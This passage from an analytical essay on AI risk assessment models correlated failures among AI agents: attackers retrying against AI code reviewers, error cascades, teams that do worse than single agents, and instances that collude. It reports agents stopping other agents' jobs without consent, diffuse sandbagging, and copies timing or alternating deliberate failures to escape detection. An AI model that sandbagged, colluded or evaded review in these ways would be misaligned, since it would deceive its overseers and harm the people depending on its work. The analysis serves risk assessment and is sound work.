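| A change that fooled the attacker's copy once | 42% | 17% |
| A change that fooled it ten times in a row | 94% | 69% |

Only about one change in 400 would fool the copy ten times in a row. But the attacker can drop a change as soon as the copy catches the flaw, so the search would take only about 450 runs, which requires little compute. This estimate assumes the attacker tries ordinary flawed changes. A skilled attacker who designs changes to mislead the model would probably need fewer runs, while one who doesn't know the company's prompt might need more.

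Random sampling also protects less well against an attacker who can retry. If θ is 0.1 on a change, all three reviewers miss the flaw only 0.1% of the time. An attacker who could submit the change a thousand times would have a 63% chance of getting it past all three at least once. Accidental flaws are rarely submitted a thousand times, so a test on ordinary changes would not measure this risk.

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* lists "adversarial exploitation" among the ways that risks spread, and defines it as harm that appears when someone optimises inputs to cause it. In one example, testers posing as attackers get past a safety filter 30% of the time, and the risk assessor uses that as partial evidence for one step in a chain of events. The assessor would also need to know whether repeated attempts are independent. If they were, at least one of ten attempts would succeed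 97% of the time. If a given attacker's method either always worked or never did, that figure would be only 30%.

An explicit event, "an attacker has an input that works", fits this case best. Given that event, β is close to 1 for instances with the same weights and prompt. Setting β to 1 without the event doesn't give a safe bound, because it puts the reviewers' failure rate at 5%, while the attacker in the last row of the table succeeds 94% of the time. A safe bound also has to replace Q_t with 1, which assumes that the attacker's input always works. If there is a 5% chance each year that a capable attacker targets the company, the bound is then 5% a year, regardless of the number of reviewers.

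### Errors that spread between instances

According to Reid and colleagues, when one agent passes its error to the next, the consequences often widen at each step. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) gives the example of an invented fact that later agents treat as an established premise. In a log, the result looks much like a common-cause failure, because several agents are wrong about the same thing.

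When one agent uses another's output, the dependence between their failures can be asymmetric. Suppose a writer makes an error on 1% of tasks, and a second agent that uses the writer's output fails 80% of the time when that output contains an error and 1% of the time otherwise. If the second agent has failed, there is only a 45% chance that the writer had failed. The beta-factor, MGL and alpha-factor models assume interchangeable components, so a single β can't give both the 80% and the 45%.

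Cascades can also make a group less reliable than one of its members. Suppose three reviewers each give a wrong verdict on 1% of changes when working alone. They then compare notes before voting, and a single mistaken reviewer persuades both of the others 80% of the time. The vote is wrong on 2.4% of changes, compared with 0.03% for independent voting and 1% for a β of 1. Discussion can also correct mistakes. If a single mistaken reviewer persuaded the others only 10% of the time, the vote would be wrong on about 0.3% of changes. Shared weights may raise the error rate, because the copies have the same blind spots.

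For a short chain of agents, the fault tree can include the conditional probabilities directly, such as the 80% and 1% above. Larger networks need a model of how errors spread. Suppose each agent sends its output to three others, and each recipient accepts an error 20% of the time. One error produces 0.6 further errors on average, so in a large network it reaches an average of 1/(1 − 0.6) = 2.5 agents, including the first. If recipients accept errors 40% of the time, one error produces 1.2 more on average, and a cascade can reach much of the system. No change in β would have predicted this shift from local to widespread errors.

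*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) proposes measuring multi-agent systems by propagation depth, cascade radius, error amplification, dependence on central agents, and recovery. A tester could plant a known error in one agent's output and record how many agents it reaches and whether any of them corrects it. The paper also suggests using structured messages, quotations from the original source, and fewer handoffs to preserve information between agents.

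The analyst can also get an upper bound here by assuming that any agent's mistake spoils the whole result. Applying β = 1 to a failure rate from separate tests does not give this bound. For the three reviewers, the bound is about 3%. For a thousand agents that each fail 1% of the time, it is almost 100%, which is safe but too high to be useful. For a large network, someone therefore has to measure how far errors spread.

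### Teams that do worse than one agent

Interaction between agents can have effects that don't begin with one agent passing an error to another. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) gave the same programming tasks to single agents and to teams of nine. Every agent in a team ran on the same Claude model. In each team, a project manager divided the work among eight programmers, who couldn't message one another.

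In one task, the agents built a program that decides from hospital records whether to treat a patient for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. They had a safety goal of catching at least 95% of cases and a cost goal of at most $1,000 per patient. No program could meet both, so the agents had to choose how much safety to give up. Programs built by teams of Claude Mythos Preview agents caught a share of sepsis cases 59 percentage points lower than programs built by single agents. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7, 35 for Opus 4.6, 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6.

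The models ranked differently by gap size on a second task, a program that recommends news articles. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17. The size of the gap therefore depends on the task and the team as well as the weights, so a company can't measure it once for a model and apply the result everywhere.

The researchers attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. They had another model read the transcripts and record whether any agent tested the complete program, noticed harm to patients, and tried to fix it. Across the five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams, but the difference fell to 4 points after controlling for those three behaviours. The explanation held up less well for the news task, where the behaviours consistently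 accounted for part of the gap with only one of the five models.

The usual calculation doesn't account for these omissions. If a single agent skipped the final test 10% of the time and nine agents decided independently, all nine would skip it once in a billion projects. With complete dependence (β = 1), they would all skip it 10% of the time. But with Mythos Preview, teams of nine ran the test less often than a single agent did, which is worse than complete dependence would imply. The rate for one agent working alone doesn't apply to an agent that expects eight others to be responsible for part of the work.

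Adding reviewers or a group chat did not reliably close the gap. Putting one agent in charge of the whole program's safety and having the manager write down the safety requirements for everyone was the most reliable remedy. The agents had the same weights as before, so the remedy did not require changing β. All the models came from one developer, and both programming tasks forced a trade-off between safety and business goals, so the results may not carry over to other models or to simpler work.

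*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared teams of agents that each act for a different person with a single agent that serves everyone, in 77 scenarios across four settings. In one setting, four to sixteen researchers shared a limited computing budget. The single agent achieved 64% of the best possible result with Claude Opus 5 and 32% with Claude Sonnet 5. Teams achieved 30% and 12% when their agents could message one another, and 7% and 2% when they couldn't.

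Testing each agent alone would have missed two behaviours that appeared in teams. In teams of four, 66% of Sonnet 5 agents and 82% of GPT-5.6-sol agents took at least one action, but in teams of sixteen only 10% and 25% did. GPT and Qwen agents also stopped or shrank other agents' jobs without consent about four to seven times per episode, while Sonnet 5 agents did so 0.59 times and Opus 5 agents never did.

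Communication helped in the computing task but not always elsewhere. In a simulated clinic, agents had to find urgent appointments on a full calendar and rebook the patients they displaced. Opus 5 teams that could not exchange messages succeeded 81.0% of the time, compared with 69.5% for teams that could. Cutting the links between agents to prevent cascades would therefore have helped in the clinic but hurt performance in the computing task. Clearer instructions had a larger effect, raising the messaging teams' success rate from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the single agent's 84.3%.

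These agents served different users and were not backups for one another, so β can't be estimated from their results. The results do support testing a team as a whole instead of calculating its failure rate from tests of single agents. The analyst can then enter the team's measured failure rate as one event in the fault tree. A bound based on tests of individual agents is hard to defend, because a group can fail in ways that none of its members does alone.

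### Instances that coordinate

*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) separates cascading failures from collusion, in which agents coordinate to get around safety constraints that apply to each of them. Colluding instances could choose which demands to fail on, so their failures would no longer occur on a random sample of demands.

Suppose three reviewers check 10,000 software changes a year. A wrong approval would cost the company $1,000 for 9,999 of them and $10 million for the remaining one. If the group wrongly approves one change a year at random, the expected cost is about $2,000. If the group chooses which change to wrongly approve, the cost can be $10 million, even though the failure rate is still one in 10,000. Multiplying the failure rate by the average damage gives the expected cost only if failures are no more likely where the damage is greater.

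Accidents can also hide a coordinated failure in the statistics. Suppose each of three reviewers makes 100 accidental mistakes a year, no two on the same change, and all three then fail together once on purpose. Three of the 303 individual failures were shared, so an analyst would estimate β at 1%. That estimate is correct for the year's failures as a whole, but it doesn't reveal the deliberate failure, which is the one that matters.

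Coordination can produce a β of zero. Ten instances could each spoil 1% of their work and take turns, so that no two failures coincide. The common-cause models would count these failures as independent, although they all result from one disposition in the weights. Anthropic's August report considers a related threat called "diffuse sandbagging". Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance, and "diffuse" suggests that it is spread over many tasks.

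Copies might coordinate without sending messages. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) tested groups of nine agents. Each agent chose resource A, chose resource B, or waited, and a group finished all eight jobs only if at least six agents chose A and at least two chose B. When the researchers gave every agent in a group a different number, about as many agents chose A overall (158 against 160 of 216), but the choices within each group became more mixed, and nine of the 24 groups finished every job.

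The agents in that experiment had no harmful aim, and the numbers were random. The result shows that a small difference in context can change how correlated choices are within a group without changing how often agents make each choice. Copies with a harmful disposition might likewise act together because they all see the same date or news story. An analyst who finds no messages between instances therefore can't conclude that their failures are independent.

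A β near 1 describes a coordinated attack on a single demand reasonably well, but it poorly describes when the attack comes. Modelling the attack as an explicit event again works better, with all the copies treated as one agent. A full model would also describe how the agents choose when to fail, with failure more likely where it achieves more and where detection is less likely. Game theory offers such models, but nobody can estimate their inputs from a record of accidental mistakes.

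If there is a 2% chance that the instances are disposed to collude, the chance of a coordinated failure caused by that disposition is at most 2%. But the analyst must combine that figure with the worst damage the instances could do together, not the average damage from their accidents. Adding reviewers with the same weights reduces neither the 2% bound nor the worst-case damage.

### How AI risk assessments treat dependence

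*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* handles a one-time uncertainty well. In a simple scenario, it multiplies the chance that a capability exists, the chance that someone misuses it if it exists, and the chance that the misuse causes harm. This product has the same form as the 2% × 10% calculation.

It describes dependence between copies mainly in words. Its list of ways that risks spread includes "correlation", which covers harm that ordinary tests miss but that can be expected when decisions are correlated across many users or instances. An assessor who thinks this applies writes a new scenario and estimates its severity and likelihood, but the definition gives no way to convert a measured ρ or β into a probability.

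The method's summary can also hide dependence between scenarios, because the overall risk level is the highest level given to any one of them. Suppose an assessment contains five equally severe scenarios, each with a 0.2% chance a year. The chance that at least one happens is about 1% if they are independent, but 0.2% if all five follow from the same disposition and the same triggering event. The overall risk level is the same in both cases. A reader could find the shared cause in the method's separate record of each scenario and its reasoning, but would have to calculate the combined chance.

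The paper acknowledges the gap and calls for ways to identify and model correlated failures across several AI systems, which it describes as the most crucial need in its discussion of uncertainty. It also suggests Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of events with a conditional probability for each link. In such a network, one event could represent the disposition and lead to all five scenarios, so evidence about the disposition would change all five probabilities.

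Bhardwaj and colleagues note that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists correlated failure among agents with the same base model as a known concern. They add that an operator who measures this correlation still doesn't know what reliability to claim. Their certificate is of little use for large teams unless someone has measured the agents together. Without that measurement, the minimum reliability it guarantees for a team of nine is zero unless the agents' average success rate exceeds about 89%.

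Anthropic's risk reports come closer to defining the explicit events that a fault tree needs. The February *Risk Report* (2026) grouped the finding of no dangerous coherent misaligned goals with the finding of limited, context-dependent misalignment under one heading. The August report makes separate claims about pervasive misalignment, context-dependent misalignment, and whether safeguards would prevent the harm. Separating the two kinds of misalignment is useful because an analyst needs the probability of a triggering condition only for the context-dependent kind.

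To turn these claims into a fault tree, an analyst would have to replace phrases such as "very unlikely" and "somewhat likely to be mitigated" with numbers. If "very unlikely" meant 2% and safeguards failed 40% of the time, the chance of harm would be 0.8%. If "very unlikely" meant 0.1% instead, the chance would be 0.04%. This 20-fold difference is larger than any change from adjusting β between 0.5 and 1.
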